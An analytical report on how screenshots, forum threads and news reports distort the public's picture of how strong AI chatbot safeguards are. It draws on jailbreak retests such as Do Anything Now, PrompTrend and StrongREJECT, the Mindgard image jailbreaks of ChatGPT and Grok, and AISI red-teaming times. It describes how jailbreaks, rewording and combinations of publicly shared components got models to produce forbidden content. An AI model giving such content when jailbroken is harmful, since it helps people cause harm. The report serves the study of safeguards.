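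The theory could also discourage testing. A user who expects a stranger to read every forbidden request may never send one, and may therefore have to rely on other people's accounts.

#### A company policy switch

The theory that a company turns each subject on or off has the most support. A user who asked a chatbot spiritual questions called hard refusals "corporate" and said they were clearly different from the main system. Some participants in the study by Wang and colleagues thought of a chatbot as its maker's representative. People also looked for commercial motives behind social media feeds. One of DeVito's participants thought Instagram promoted celebrities because it made money from them. These views are close to the theory, but none of these participants is on record as holding it.

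Companies do decide which subjects their chatbots may discuss, as Anthropic did with biology questions on Fable 5. But it is a mistake to treat a single reply as a statement of company policy, because a refusal may be a false alarm on a subject the company permits.

An answer would mislead a believer in this theory even more than a refusal would, because they could get past a safeguard without realising it. If they asked for something dangerous and received it, they would conclude that the company allowed the request, rather than that its protection had failed. They might then compare companies by how permissive they seemed. The user with the spiritual questions did something similar after ChatGPT refused, switching to Gemini and finding that it could at least offer some guidance.

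## How do screenshots and forum threads change what people see?

People who have never tested a safeguard can still form a firm opinion of it from other people's posts. Those posts are a biased sample. Users rarely share polite refusals because few people want to see them, but a post showing a chatbot giving forbidden help can attract a large audience.

### How selection hides the failure rate

Suppose people make a million attempts to get past a safeguard, and someone posts the 20 most striking successes in a forum thread. If the safeguard fails 0.1% of the time, about 1,000 attempts succeed. If it fails 10% of the time, about 100,000 succeed. Either way, there are far more than 20 successes to choose from, so a reader can learn almost nothing from the thread about the failure rate.

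In the earlier example, the user's confidence that the safeguard was strong fell from 50% to 3% after one success, because a success was 30 times as likely with a weak safeguard as with a strong one. A full thread is about equally likely with either safeguard, so it should barely change the reader's confidence.

If the screenshots are genuine, the thread shows that the safeguard can fail. A reader who knows how many attempts people made can also work out a rough minimum for the failure rate. Twenty successes in a million attempts would be a rate of 0.002%, and the true rate is unlikely to be much lower. Readers of a real thread usually don't know how many attempts there were.

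The weaker safeguard's thread might look worse. If one success in 1,000 is alarming, the stronger safeguard would produce about one alarming reply and the weaker one about 100. The weaker safeguard's thread would also fill faster. At 10,000 attempts a day, it would reach 20 successes in about half an hour, while the stronger safeguard's thread would take two days. But a reader who finds only one finished thread can't compare the two.

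Real forums also contain some refusals. Let p be the success rate per attempt, s the share of successes that people post, and r the share of refusals that they post. Then:

share of posts that show a success = ps / (ps + (1 − p)r)

If people post half of all successes and one refusal in 1,000, a million attempts would produce these posts:

| Success rate per attempt | Successes posted | Refusals posted | Share of posts that show a success |
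|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 500 | 999 | 33% |
| 1% | 5,000 | 990 | 83% |
| 10% | 50,000 | 900 | 98% |

Someone who took the posts at face value would think the middle safeguard failed five times out of six, when it fails once in 100. A reader could correct for this if they knew that people were 500 times as likely to post a success as a refusal. The posts show about five successes for each refusal, and dividing by 500 gives one success per 100 refusals. But nobody knows how much more likely people are to post a success on a real forum, and this probably changes with what they find amusing at the time.

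People also share refusals that seem absurd, as the newsletter writer did with Fable 5. A reader who mostly sees these complaints may think a product is stricter than it is, while someone on a jailbreak forum may think the same product has no protection at all.

### Do readers allow for what they can't see?

*What You See Is All There Is* (Enke, 2020) tested how well people correct for missing evidence when they know exactly why it is missing. Participants at the University of Bonn estimated the average of six numbers, which a computer had drawn at random from 50, 70, 90, 110, 130 and 150. Each participant saw one number and guessed whether the average was above or below 100. The computer then showed every remaining number on the side of 100 they had guessed, and added numbers from the other side only if it needed them to make up three. Participants had to answer questions about this rule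 correctly before they could begin.

In one round, someone who guessed "above" would see 150, 110, 150 and 110, with two numbers missing. The missing numbers had to be 50, 70 or 90, which average 70, so the best estimate was:

(150 + 110 + 150 + 110 + 70 + 70) / 6 = 110

Mistakenly averaging only the visible numbers gives 130. A control group of 38 people, who saw a 70 in place of each missing number, gave an average answer of 109.8. The 74 people who had to account for the missing numbers on their own gave an average answer of 119.4, almost halfway from the control group's average to 130.

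That average combines two very different groups. In the main experiment and two variants, about half of the participants used a reasonably consistent method from round to round. Of these, 87% either corrected fully for the missing numbers or ignored them completely.

To find the cause, Enke then had the computer hide numbers at random, which left no bias to correct. Many people still just averaged the numbers on the screen. They made smaller errors when the numbers were simpler or fewer, and a reminder to think about the numbers they couldn't see cut the error by about half. Telling people the true average after each round didn't help. Enke concludes that many participants never thought of the missing numbers.

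Readers of a thread have a harder job, because nobody tells them how posters choose what to share. *Some conditions (not) affecting selection neglect* (López-Pérez, Pintér and Sánchez-Mangas, 2022) varied how much people knew about the selection. Each of 186 students in Valencia had a virtual urn of 100 red and blue balls, and knew it was equally likely to contain 10, 40 or 60 red ones. In each of ten rounds, the computer drew five balls, putting each one back before drawing the next. It showed the student every red ball it drew but only about one in ten of the blue ones. The student then guessed how many of the 100 balls were red.

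This urn is a small model of a forum if red balls stand for successful jailbreaks and blue balls for refusals. Even an urn with only 10 red balls would, on average, show slightly more red than blue.

| What students knew | Share of guesses that 60 balls were red |
|---|---|
| The exact rule for hiding balls | 31.3% |
| That some draws were hidden, but not which | 53.1% |
| Nothing about hidden draws | 56.6% |

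A perfectly informed group would have guessed 60 about a third of the time. Students who knew the rule came close to that, while those who knew only that something was missing did little better than those who knew nothing. All three groups grew more confident as the rounds went on, and misled students were as confident as well-informed ones. They often saw almost nothing but red balls, which didn't make them more cautious even though no urn could contain more than 60. Training in statistics made no difference. The most reflective students were more likely to overestimate, because they applied the wrong method more consistently.

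Even when they knew the rule, many of Enke's participants ignored the missing numbers, while the Valencia students generally did not. The most likely explanation is that the students had an easier task, with only three possible answers. The two groups other than the Valencia students are a better guide to forum readers, because even a sceptical reader knows only that some attempts are missing.

Experience may help forum readers more than these results suggest. Most people know that social media rewards outrageous posts, and they may discount a thread even if they can't say by how much. The experiments were designed so that this kind of knowledge wouldn't help. They also used numbers and coloured balls, so they don't measure how far readers misjudge an AI safeguard.

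### What a screenshot leaves out

The selection model assumes that every post shows a real success, but a reader can rarely be sure of that. A shocking reply to a seemingly innocent question may come from a chatbot following instructions that the screenshot doesn't show. The user may have asked it in an earlier message to play a villain or to repeat a sentence word for word, then cropped that message out. Many chatbots also let users save custom instructions that apply to every conversation but don't appear in the chat.

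Users can also alter the words before taking a screenshot. Desktop browsers come with developer tools that let anyone rewrite the text of a page on their own screen. The screenshot has the right fonts and layout, and it shows no trace of image editing because the user changed the page rather than the image.

Even a genuine, complete screenshot often doesn't show the name of the model, the date, or how many attempts the user had already made. The reader can't tell whether the reply came on the first try or the fiftieth, or whether the company has since fixed the fault.

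Faked screenshots became a public issue in May 2024, when Google began showing AI-written summaries, called AI Overviews, to everyone who used its search engine in the United States. Users soon shared screenshots of terrible advice. Some were real, including suggestions to eat rocks and to use glue to keep cheese on pizza. In its statement *AI Overviews*, Google traced the rock advice to a satirical article and the glue advice to discussion forums. It said people had also shared "a very large number of faked screenshots". Some of these appeared to show dangerous advice about leaving dogs in cars, smoking while pregnant, and depression, but Google said those overviews "never appeared".

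Quartz's list of viral cases included a Google AI overview that suggested a depressed user jump off the Golden Gate Bridge. Quartz also reported Google's complaint about fake screenshots, including one about depression. Google didn't identify that screenshot, so it may or may not have been the same one. Readers had to decide whether to believe an anonymous poster or a company with an interest in defending its product.

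The company encouraged people to run the searches themselves. By then it had already made more than a dozen technical changes to the feature, so this was a poor test. A search could confirm a fault that was still there, but a normal result didn't prove that a screenshot was fake.

Google also published a failure rate, which forum threads almost never include. It had found content policy violations on fewer than one in 7 million unique queries that produced an AI Overview. The figure comes from Google's own checks, and it covers harmful or obscene material, so it probably leaves out many answers that were merely wrong. At that rate, a billion such queries could still include about 140 violations, enough to fill seven threads with 20 examples each.

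Google pointed out that practically nobody had asked how many rocks to eat before the screenshots went viral. That is reassuring about bad advice, since few people would have come across the answer by accident. Rarity would be much less reassuring if a safeguard had failed, because people who want forbidden help can copy a rare request once someone posts it, and an obscure failure can then become common.

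### The ChatGPT images of June 2026

Mindgard, a British company that tests AI systems for weaknesses, told OpenAI in May 2026 that ChatGPT's image generator could be made to produce violent and sexual pictures, according to Malwarebytes' *ChatGPT produced graphic violent images that shocked researchers* (2026). In early June, disturbing images from ChatGPT spread on X. If the pictures were what the posters said they were, people who saw them could conclude that the safeguards had failed at least once, but they couldn't tell how many harmless pictures or refusals had come first.

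By 18 June the BBC had reported Mindgard's findings. The researchers had slightly changed a popular joke prompt, and ChatGPT had responded with images they said they had not explicitly asked for. Some showed severe injuries or hinted at sexual crimes, according to a Ukrainian account, InternetUA's *ChatGPT генерує жорстокі зображення без прямих вказівок* (2026). Mindgard knew what it had typed and could have counted its failed attempts, so it had a much better basis for judgement than anyone on X. The public accounts mostly described the images.

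The News International's *ChatGPT safety concerns grow over sexual, violent images created with simple prompts* (2026) quotes OpenAI's response to the images: "After investigating this trend, we've introduced additional safeguards against this type of prompt". OpenAI didn't dismiss the images as fakes, and its response gave readers better evidence of a real fault than any screenshot. The word "trend" also suggests that OpenAI had seen other people using similar prompts. OpenAI was probably the only party that could have estimated how often ordinary users succeeded, because it had access to its own traffic, but the quoted statement contains no figures.

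Mindgard replied that a follow-up audit had found the same behaviour "with only minor variation of the prompt". It suspected that OpenAI had added a simple filter without changing the model's underlying tendency. That was a guess, since outsiders can't see the filters. Readers could reasonably infer that the repair was incomplete, but not how much it had helped. Mindgard's statement would have been true even if the original prompt had worked half the time and the new one only once in fifty attempts.

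In one online discussion of the findings, at least two commenters said they had tried the prompt and couldn't reproduce the result. Only someone who read far into the thread would have found these comments. OpenAI may also have already changed the product by the time they tested it.

In July, Mindgard told the news site Axios that the same technique worked on Grok and supplied a video. *Grok jailbreak creates sexual, violent images* (Axios, 2026) reports that Grok repeatedly refused when Axios journalists used the prompt. Mindgard replied that repeated attempts can eventually succeed.

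Both accounts could be accurate. If a prompt works on 5% of attempts, ten attempts in a row will all fail about 60% of the time. Someone who saw only the video would think Grok was easy to break, while someone who saw only the refusals the journalists got would think it was secure. Axios printed both accounts, so its readers had more information than either of these people. But readers also needed to know roughly how many attempts the prompt took, because no number of refusals could refute a claim that it works "eventually".

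Malwarebytes describes another investigation of Grok that did include counts. Reporters got sexualised images from 45 of 55 prompts (82%), and from 29 of 43 (67%) in a second round five days later. With so few prompts, the fall might be partly chance, but readers can still see that the problem was common and had not gone away.

### One finding, many reports

A person following the ChatGPT story could easily have seen it five or six times. TechCentral.ie's *Vulnerability in ChatGPT makes violent and explicit images possible* (2026) credits the BBC, as do several other reports. All of them trace back to one company's tests, so reading the story in five places provides no more evidence that the safeguard failed than reading it once.

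The reports also differ on which version of ChatGPT Mindgard tested. TechCentral.ie says it was the current one. The News International says it was GPT-5.4 and calls that the latest version, while InternetUA calls GPT-5.4 the second most recent. Even the correct version number might not identify the model that generated the images, because OpenAI's April 2026 system card for ChatGPT Images 2.0 describes a separate image model.

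The reports also differ on timing, which someone would need to know to work out whether the fault still existed. CybersecAsia's *Generative AI chatbot found to autonomously generate violent images from benign prompts* refers to disclosures in January 2026, not May. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Rushes To Stop ChatGPT Creating Fake 'S** Crime Scene' Images* says OpenAI added protections after the BBC contacted it, whereas InternetUA places the announcement after the BBC published. Malwarebytes implies that OpenAI responded after 22 June, although The News International had quoted the response four days earlier.

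People are poor at noticing when several reports share a source. Enke and Zimmermann (2019), in *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation*, found that many participants counted overlapping information as if each piece were new, which made their beliefs swing too far. On a scale from 0 (no double-counting) to 1 (complete double-counting), the median score was 0.68 among 47 people whose information overlapped and 0.05 among 47 whose information didn't.

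Higher pay barely helped, with a median of 0.65. In a simpler version of the task, the median fell to zero. According to *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation*, most participants could do the necessary arithmetic but approached the problem in the wrong way. Drawing their attention to the independent information behind the reports made a large difference.

Counting the same success more than once can cause an enormous error when the evidence is strong. In the earlier example, each success divided the odds that a safeguard was strong by 30. A user who began with even odds and mistook five reports of one success for five separate successes would end up with odds of about 1 to 24 million. The correct odds are 1 to 30, assuming nobody selected the success for its shock value.

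Ordinary readers don't do this calculation, and they may well recognise the same photograph or expert in two articles. The mistake is easier to make with forum posts. Ten people who copy a prompt from one thread and post their results have made ten real attempts but tested only one weakness. Their posts are good evidence that the prompt works repeatedly, but they give little reason to think the safeguard has ten weaknesses.

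### Why a story can outweigh a number

Developers sometimes publish failure rates, which readers could compare with the screenshots. How much these numbers influence readers probably depends on the subject. *When poignant stories outweigh cold hard facts* (Freling, Yang and colleagues, 2020) combined the results of 61 papers that compared the persuasive power of anecdotes and statistics. Anecdotes were more persuasive when people were emotionally engaged, for instance because the threat was severe, concerned health or affected them personally. Statistics were more persuasive when engagement was low.

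People are likely to react emotionally to a realistic picture of a murdered woman or the thought of a classmate making a fake nude. A low failure rate in a developer's report may do little to reassure them about such cases, though they might accept the developer's figures on how often a chatbot reproduces song lyrics.

Freling and colleagues examined what persuades people, which can differ from what is true. Sometimes an anecdote deserves more weight than a statistic. If anyone could copy a bypass for chatbot A from a forum, that would matter far more than the chatbot's 0.1% failure rate.

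Anecdotes also influence people who never see the original post. In *Stories as Informal Lessons About Security*, Rader, Wash and Brooks (2012) surveyed 301 students, most of whom had learned lessons from stories about computer security incidents told by family and friends. These stories affected how the students thought about security and how they later behaved. Many students had retold a story, so one incident could influence a chain of people.

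In *Replication*, Pfeffer, Mai and colleagues repeated the survey with 299 people of more varied ages and education. They confirmed many of the original findings, including that people are more likely to learn from and pass on some kinds of story than others. Younger and more educated people were less likely to change their thinking because of a story.

Both surveys relied on people's memories, and people are more likely to remember a good story than a dull one. This may exaggerate the influence of stories in general, but it also means that posts continue to lose their duller details as people retell them outside the forum. A man who tells his sister that ChatGPT "makes horror pictures" has probably left out the altered prompt and the company's fix, if he ever knew about them.

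Exaggerated fears about home computers can still lead people to take sensible precautions. But a story that exaggerates how weak a chatbot's safeguards are doesn't help most people protect themselves, because they can't change the safeguards. It might even encourage a few of them to ask for forbidden help they had assumed they couldn't get.

### From continuing jailbreaks to failed research

In the same discussion where people failed to reproduce Mindgard's result, one commenter argued that language models have no "safety" at all and that their design makes such problems impossible to fix. On this view, research on safeguards has failed and will keep failing. Malwarebytes was milder, calling the safety guarantees of commercial image generators "marketing copy with footnotes" but adding that the filters work for most casual users most of the time, though they might not stop a determined person.

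The commenter was right that jailbreaks keep appearing, and the field has not succeeded if success means a safeguard that nobody can ever break. Rumman Chowdhury, executive director of the AI evaluation group Humane Intelligence, told BBC readers to expect each new protection to lead to new ways round it. Anthropic itself doubts that it can rule out every bypass.

Jailbreaks can keep appearing at a steady rate even while safeguards improve a great deal. People would post a successful attack whether it took one minute or six weeks of expert work, and the screenshots might look identical. The number of people searching matters too. If 1,000 people each find one jailbreak a year, forums receive 1,000 a year. If safeguards become 100 times harder to break while the number of searchers grows to 100,000, forums still receive 1,000 a year.

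Finding out whether research has made safeguards stronger would require measuring their worst-case strength in successive years. The commenter's claim about design needs different evidence. Others in the discussion argued over whether a model can ever reliably separate its developer's instructions from a user's text, and whether anyone has proved that it can't. More jailbreaks wouldn't settle that argument, because both sides already accept that current models can be broken.

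## Do the methods that forums share work when researchers retest them?

Researchers can check whether a shared jailbreak works by running it many times and counting the successes. Retests found that jailbreaks shared in 2023 worked very often until OpenAI updated its model, and that those shared in 2025 rarely worked. These results aren't directly comparable, because the researchers ran different tests and defined success differently.

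### Jailbreaks from 2022 and 2023

In *Do Anything Now*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) collected 15,140 prompts shared between December 2022 and December 2023, from 14 sources across Reddit, the chat service Discord, prompt-sharing websites and public datasets. Users of these platforms had marked 1,405 of the prompts as jailbreaks.

Most contributors were amateurs. Of the 803 accounts that shared a jailbreak, 632 (79%) did so only once, and just 28 kept refining and sharing jailbreaks for more than 100 days. People often argued in the comments about whether a prompt worked.

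The researchers sorted the jailbreaks into 131 families with similar wording. About nine in ten families had fewer than nine members, and these lasted 42 days on average. The larger families lasted 208 days and spread much more widely. Shen and colleagues suggest that people pass on what works, but in their own tests on GPT-3.5, the model then behind ChatGPT, jailbreaks from the large families succeeded only slightly more often than a sample from the small ones (68.5% versus 64.4%).

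For the main test, the researchers took five jailbreaks from each of the 11 largest families. They combined each jailbreak with 390 questions on subjects that OpenAI's rules restricted and sent every combination five times, for a total of 107,250 attempts. An attempt counted as a success if the reply answered the question, but not if it refused or only made general remarks about the subject.

GPT-3.5 answered 41% of the questions even without a jailbreak, mostly because some subjects were mild. It answered 97% of plain questions about political lobbying, for example. Jailbreaks made far more difference on subjects the model usually refused, such as fraud, where the success rate rose from 0.7% to 63%.

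Many prompts that people called jailbreaks had a narrow use. In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) relabelled 2,674 prompts that the released dataset marked as jailbreaks, up from 1,405 in the original analysis. They found 866 that a person could combine with any forbidden request and 72 that already had a request attached. Many of the others were long role-playing stories that suited only one purpose. Such a story may well have worked, but its success is weak evidence that the same chatbot would explain how to commit fraud.

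### What one update changed

Shen and colleagues ran the same jailbreaks on three versions of GPT-3.5:

| Version | Plain questions answered | Answered with a jailbreak | Answered with the most effective jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | 41.0% | 68.5% | 99.8% |
| June 2023 | 41.3% | 67.1% | 99.7% |
| November 2023 | 41.6% | 10.3% | 47.7% |

The jailbreaks stayed the same, so the fall in November must have come from a change to OpenAI's system. By then, adding a typical forum jailbreak to a question made an answer much less likely. The new version even refused to add one and one when the sum came with some of these jailbreaks, which suggests it had learned to recognise the jailbreaks themselves.

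Someone who copied an old post that November and got a refusal could easily have overrated the safeguards, because a post's text can stop working while the weakness it points to remains. Lightly rewording the most effective jailbreaks raised their success rate from 47.7% to as much as 85.7%, and three of the 129 jailbreaks sampled from smaller families still worked more than 80% of the time.

Forums had no reliable way to mark a jailbreak as out of date. One site, JailbreakChat, let users vote on whether each jailbreak worked and listed those with the most net votes first. But the votes didn't record how many attempts each user made, and a jailbreak could stay near the top after an update broke it unless earlier voters changed their votes.

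Developers can read the same forums. Piet and colleagues trained a small model to detect jailbreaks, using examples from early 2023. It missed about 4% of the jailbreaks that appeared over the following months. When they retrained it every week on its own classifications, it missed 0.3%, with one false alarm per 1,000 harmless messages. They assumed that nobody was adapting jailbreaks to avoid the detector, so a determined attacker would probably have evaded it more often.

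### The 2025 retest

For *PrompTrend* (2025), Gasmi, Guesmi and colleagues collected newer material from online communities between January and May 2025. After removing near-duplicates, they had 198 items. They made 71 altered versions of each and tried them on nine commercial models, four from OpenAI and five from Anthropic.

| Source | Items | Success on all models | Success on Anthropic models | Success on OpenAI models |
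|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discord | 85 | 2.8% | 3.9% | 1.6% |
| Reddit | 62 | 2.1% | 2.4% | 1.7% |
| Security forums | 15 | 1.7% | 1.9% | 1.5% |
| GitHub, a site for sharing code | 36 | 1.3% | 0.9% | 1.8% |

Discord's lead comes entirely from the Anthropic models. On OpenAI's models, the items from GitHub did slightly better than those from Discord.

An attempt counted as a success only if the model produced harmful content. Software sorted the clear cases by keyword, and people reviewed the ambiguous ones. The models refused 52.9% of attempts, and 2.0% succeeded. Another 44.9% were classed as "neutral" because the reply was ambiguous or only partly compliant.

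These percentages don't show how many of the 198 items worked. Each item had 71 versions, so a 2.8% success rate means an average of two successes per item on each model. If the attempts were independent, about 87% of the Discord items would have worked at least once on a typical model. The published results don't include the true share, but it is probably lower because successes tend to cluster in a few items.

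Two other figures in the paper seem to contradict the 2.0%. Gasmi and colleagues also scored each item for risk, and report success rates of 11.3% for low-risk items and 16.9% for moderate-risk ones. Most likely, a test counted as a success here if it worked on any of the nine models, since nine chances at about 2% each could produce rates of this size. The rates come from 22,152 tests, which is exactly 71 versions of each of 312 items, the number in the collection before the researchers removed near-duplicates. This suggests that they tested the near-duplicates too, in which case widely copied methods would count more than once.

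### Why the 2025 rates are so low

Developers may have fixed some weaknesses after people posted about them, as OpenAI apparently did in 2023. To measure this, researchers would have to test each method on the model as it was on the day of the post and again later. Gasmi and colleagues designed their system to repeat its tests after 7, 30, 90 and 180 days, but left the repeat tests for future work.

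The researchers also defined success more strictly than many posters would. A poster who counted everything except a clear refusal as a success would have reported a rate of about 47%, more than 20 times the researchers' figure.

Posters and researchers may also differ in how many attempts they make. A method that rarely works may succeed only for someone who tries it many times, even though making fewer attempts doesn't lower the average success rate per attempt. This may be why the Grok jailbreak worked for Mindgard but not for the Axios journalists.

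Altering the wording may have broken methods that depended on the exact text. A few bad alterations can't explain the low average, because even the most successful alteration worked only 4.9% of the time. But there are no separate results for the original wording, which could have done better.

Finally, some posters may have exaggerated, or mistaken a harmless reply for a dangerous one. Threads over-represent successes even when every poster is honest. The collection may also include items that nobody had claimed were reliable, since the system chose them by keywords and a language model's judgement of how relevant they were to security.

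The study can't separate these explanations. Shen and colleagues' comparison of three versions is better evidence about updates, because it changed only the model.

Methods from academic papers seem to hold up better. *Jailbreak Foundry* (2026) describes a system that rebuilds published attacks and compares their success rates with the original figures. Sixteen attacks succeeded more often than reported and 14 less often, and the average gap in either direction was 5.7 percentage points. Papers usually name the model, the requests and the rule for success, which forum posts often leave out. A reproducible success rate may still be misleading if the rule for success is too generous.

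### When a model agrees but doesn't help

Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, tried to reproduce a published method with a reported success rate of 43% against GPT-4. The original paper had shown part of a reply that appeared to give bomb-making instructions. When Souly and colleagues ran the method, the replies were mostly vacuous or incoherent, and the full text contained no usable information about explosives. A cropped screenshot could mislead readers in the same way by showing only the part of a reply that looks harmful.

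They call such cases empty jailbreaks, and designed a scoring rule to detect them:

score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

Here "refused" is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise, while "specific" and "convincing" each range from 0 to 1. If a chatbot agrees to help with a fraud but gives only vague advice, rated 0.25 for both "specific" and "convincing", the reply scores 0.25. Someone who checked only whether the chatbot refused would count the reply as a complete success.

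To check the new rule, the researchers had five people rate each of 1,361 replies. The new rule overstated these ratings by an average of 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.48 for counting every reply without a standard refusal phrase as a success.

Most of the 37 jailbreaks the researchers then tested scored poorly on GPT-4o and two other models, and claims about individual methods were often exaggerated. But the safeguards were still weak in the worst case, because an attacker who could pick the best jailbreak for each request would have scored at least 0.95 on all three models.

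The measured success rate still depends heavily on the rule for counting successes. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) tested eight methods on three small open models. One method succeeded on 96.0% of requests when any reply without a refusal phrase counted, but on 2.7% when an AI judge also required a specific and convincing answer. On one model, 31 of the 50 replies reviewed only restated the request.

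*JailMeter* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses an even stricter standard, counting a jailbreak as successful only if the model answers the harmful question completely, as it would answer a harmless one. This is a good test of whether an attacker got everything they asked for, but it could miss partial help that a skilled person could complete.

A poster who counts any compliant reply as a success is reporting that the model didn't refuse. That can reveal a real fault, because the model should have refused, but it doesn't show that anyone could use the reply to do harm. Most posters don't know enough to judge whether someone could.

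Posters may also credit a method with a success they would have had without it, like the user who thinks adding "please" made the difference. When Nguyen and colleagues sent 50 forbidden requests to Llama 2 once each, with no jailbreak, every reply contained a refusal phrase and none satisfied the stricter judge. When they sent each request 100 times, every request got at least one reply without a refusal phrase, and half got at least one that satisfied the stricter judge. However, Llama 2 is an old, small model, and nobody has established how accurate the judge was.

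### Stronger models lose less quality

Souly and colleagues suspected that jailbreaks produced poor answers partly because they made models less capable. To test this, they tried the jailbreaks on a model without safety training, which would answer anyway, and on GPT-4o with harmless exam questions. In both tests, the jailbreaks that were best at overcoming refusals tended to reduce answer quality the most.

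*The Jailbreak Tax* (2025) defines this loss as the fraction of a model's normal performance that disappears under a jailbreak. If a model usually answers 80% of questions correctly but only 60% when jailbroken, the tax is (80 − 60) / 80, or 25%.

Jailbreaks have impaired models' performance less as models have improved. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), researchers at Anthropic applied 28 jailbreaks to five Claude models and gave them multiple-choice questions, mainly about biology. The weakest model, Haiku 4.5, lost an average of 33.1% of its normal performance. The strongest, Opus 4.6, lost 7.7% when it had the most time to reason, and about 2% under the most effective attack.

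Someone copying a jailbreak from a forum would probably lose more, because Zhu and colleagues tried ten ways of asking for each jailbreak and kept the best result, and most of their jailbreaks came from experienced testers. Answering multiple-choice questions is also easier than carrying out a long task. In an early test on a long task, a version of Opus 4.6 without the usual refusals lost an average of 40%.

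In 2024, sceptical readers had good reason to suspect that a compliant reply in a screenshot was useless. They have less reason to suspect this of a detailed reply from a strong recent model, although Nguyen and colleagues' results show that small models still produce useless replies.

### Counting toxic conversations

Unlike forums, chat records include attempts that nobody chose to post. *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking* (Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian, 2025) combined 2.2 million conversations from six public collections. Software rated how toxic each side's messages were, meaning roughly how abusive, hateful or threatening. The researchers labelled a conversation a successful jailbreak if both the user and the chatbot were toxic (36,288 conversations), an unsuccessful one if only the user was (73,941), and normal otherwise.

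The labels ignore what the user was trying to do, so although 36,288 is 33% of the two groups combined, safeguards did not necessarily fail a third of the time. If a novelist and a chatbot wrote an angry argument together, that could count as a successful jailbreak. A user who only swore at a chatbot and got a civil reply would count as a failed attacker. A polite request for a nerve agent recipe, answered in calm technical language, would count as normal.

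The conversations aren't a random sample of chatbot use either. Two of the collections come from the DEF CON contests, and another from a site that encouraged people to share their wildest chats. The combined ratio depends partly on how many conversations each collection supplied.

The labels are more useful for tracking changes over time. In the one large collection that spans a long period and has dates, chatbot replies became less toxic in June 2023 and mostly stayed that way. Users' messages remained about as toxic as before, so the models had probably changed. Creo and colleagues attribute the drop to updates to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

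Less toxic replies don't necessarily mean stronger safeguards against jailbreaks. In Shen and colleagues' tests, forum jailbreaks worked almost as often on the June 2023 version of GPT-3.5 as on the March version, and their success rate didn't fall sharply until the November version.

### Forum ideas on the models of 2026

Nobody seems to have retested forum posts word for word on the leading models of 2026. The closest study is *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI. The researchers gathered 67 jailbreak components from academic papers, code repositories, forums, social media and chat servers, and added a few of their own. They rewrote most of this material because they expected developers to have blocked widely shared texts.

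In July 2026 they tested 1,000 random combinations of these components and 500 that experts had put together. They called a combination universal if it worked on more than 75% of the requests in at least one of five areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert combinations |
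|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 |

Once adapted, publicly shared ideas could therefore still defeat two of the four products. On Grok, about 6% of the random combinations were universal, compared with 77% of the experts' choices, so knowing which ideas to combine mattered a great deal. Forum users might do worse than the random combinations if they copied an old text unchanged, or better if they followed a recent, well-tested post.

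The zeros for GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 apply only to this kind of attack. By the rule of three, a random combination of the same components would be universal less than about 0.3% of the time. But Timm and colleagues left out methods that adjust each attempt based on the model's last reply, which people on forums can do by hand. The table would also leave out a jailbreak that worked on half the requests in every area, although the person who found it would probably have posted it as a success.

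## Are public beliefs about safeguard strength wrong, and in which direction?

FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 in July 2026, but people who followed the news in June might have expected one. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* (2026) reported that someone had bypassed the model's restriction on cyberattacks within days. Also in June, Anthropic said that testers had spent thousands of hours on the safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak.

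To decide whether the public is wrong, we need to know how strong the safeguards are and what people believe about them. Testers have published a good deal about the strength of a few products' safeguards, but there is much less evidence about beliefs because the main polls cover related subjects instead.

### How long experts need

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has its specialists attack leading models and records how long the attacks take. By December 2025, when AISI published its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the specialists had found a universal jailbreak for every system they tested. These jailbreaks reliably produced forbidden answers almost as accurate as those of a similar model with no safeguards.

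AISI compared two leading systems, released six months apart, on requests about biological misuse. An expert needed 10 minutes to bypass the safeguards on one and more than seven hours on the other. For the faster bypass, the expert only had to find and apply a weakness that was already public. The slower one required a new attack, which AISI expects would take a novice far longer to develop.

The UK government described this to the public as a roughly 40-fold improvement between model generations. That is a fair summary of the two times, but they come from one test on each of two products, on one of the most heavily defended subjects. AISI found much less progress on other subjects and on some other systems. *State of Jailbreaks*, by AISI researcher Davies (2025), gave figures of 5 hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content.

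Davies also found that open-weight models, which users can download, were 15 times easier to break than closed ones. Users can easily remove the trained refusals and switch off any separate filters, and the developer can't fix copies that people have already downloaded.

Tests published in 2026 mostly concern cyberattacks:

| Tester | Safeguards tested | Result | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | GPT-5.5 | Universal jailbreak | 6 hours |
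| AISI | Fable 5 | Answers to single questions about cyberattacks | A few hours |
| AISI | Fable 5 | Some steps of longer attacks, but no reliable way to complete them | About two more days |
| Trajectory Labs | Similar to Fable 5's, on Opus 4.8 | One working attack on a web browser | Five days to adapt an earlier method |
| 10a Labs | Similar to Fable 5's, mostly on Opus 4.8 | No success in creating ransomware | About 20 hours |

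The GPT-5.5 result comes from the news site The Decoder, which also reports that OpenAI then updated its safeguards and that AISI couldn't verify the final version. The other results come from Anthropic's June system card for Fable 5.

AISI warned against ranking the products by these times. It said its times didn't measure how robust Fable 5 was compared with other models, because it had little time to test Fable and had to adapt its methods to long tasks. The testers also had different goals.

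The same problem makes the results of Anthropic's bug bounty look inconsistent with AISI's. The bounty, run with Gray Swan, pays outsiders for successful attacks. By 5 June, contestants in its public contest had spent roughly 1,000 hours making about 100,000 attempts on Opus 4.8 with safeguards similar to Fable's. They had found no universal jailbreak and only two that each worked on a single task. A private contest on Fable itself had produced no successes in 2,000 submissions.

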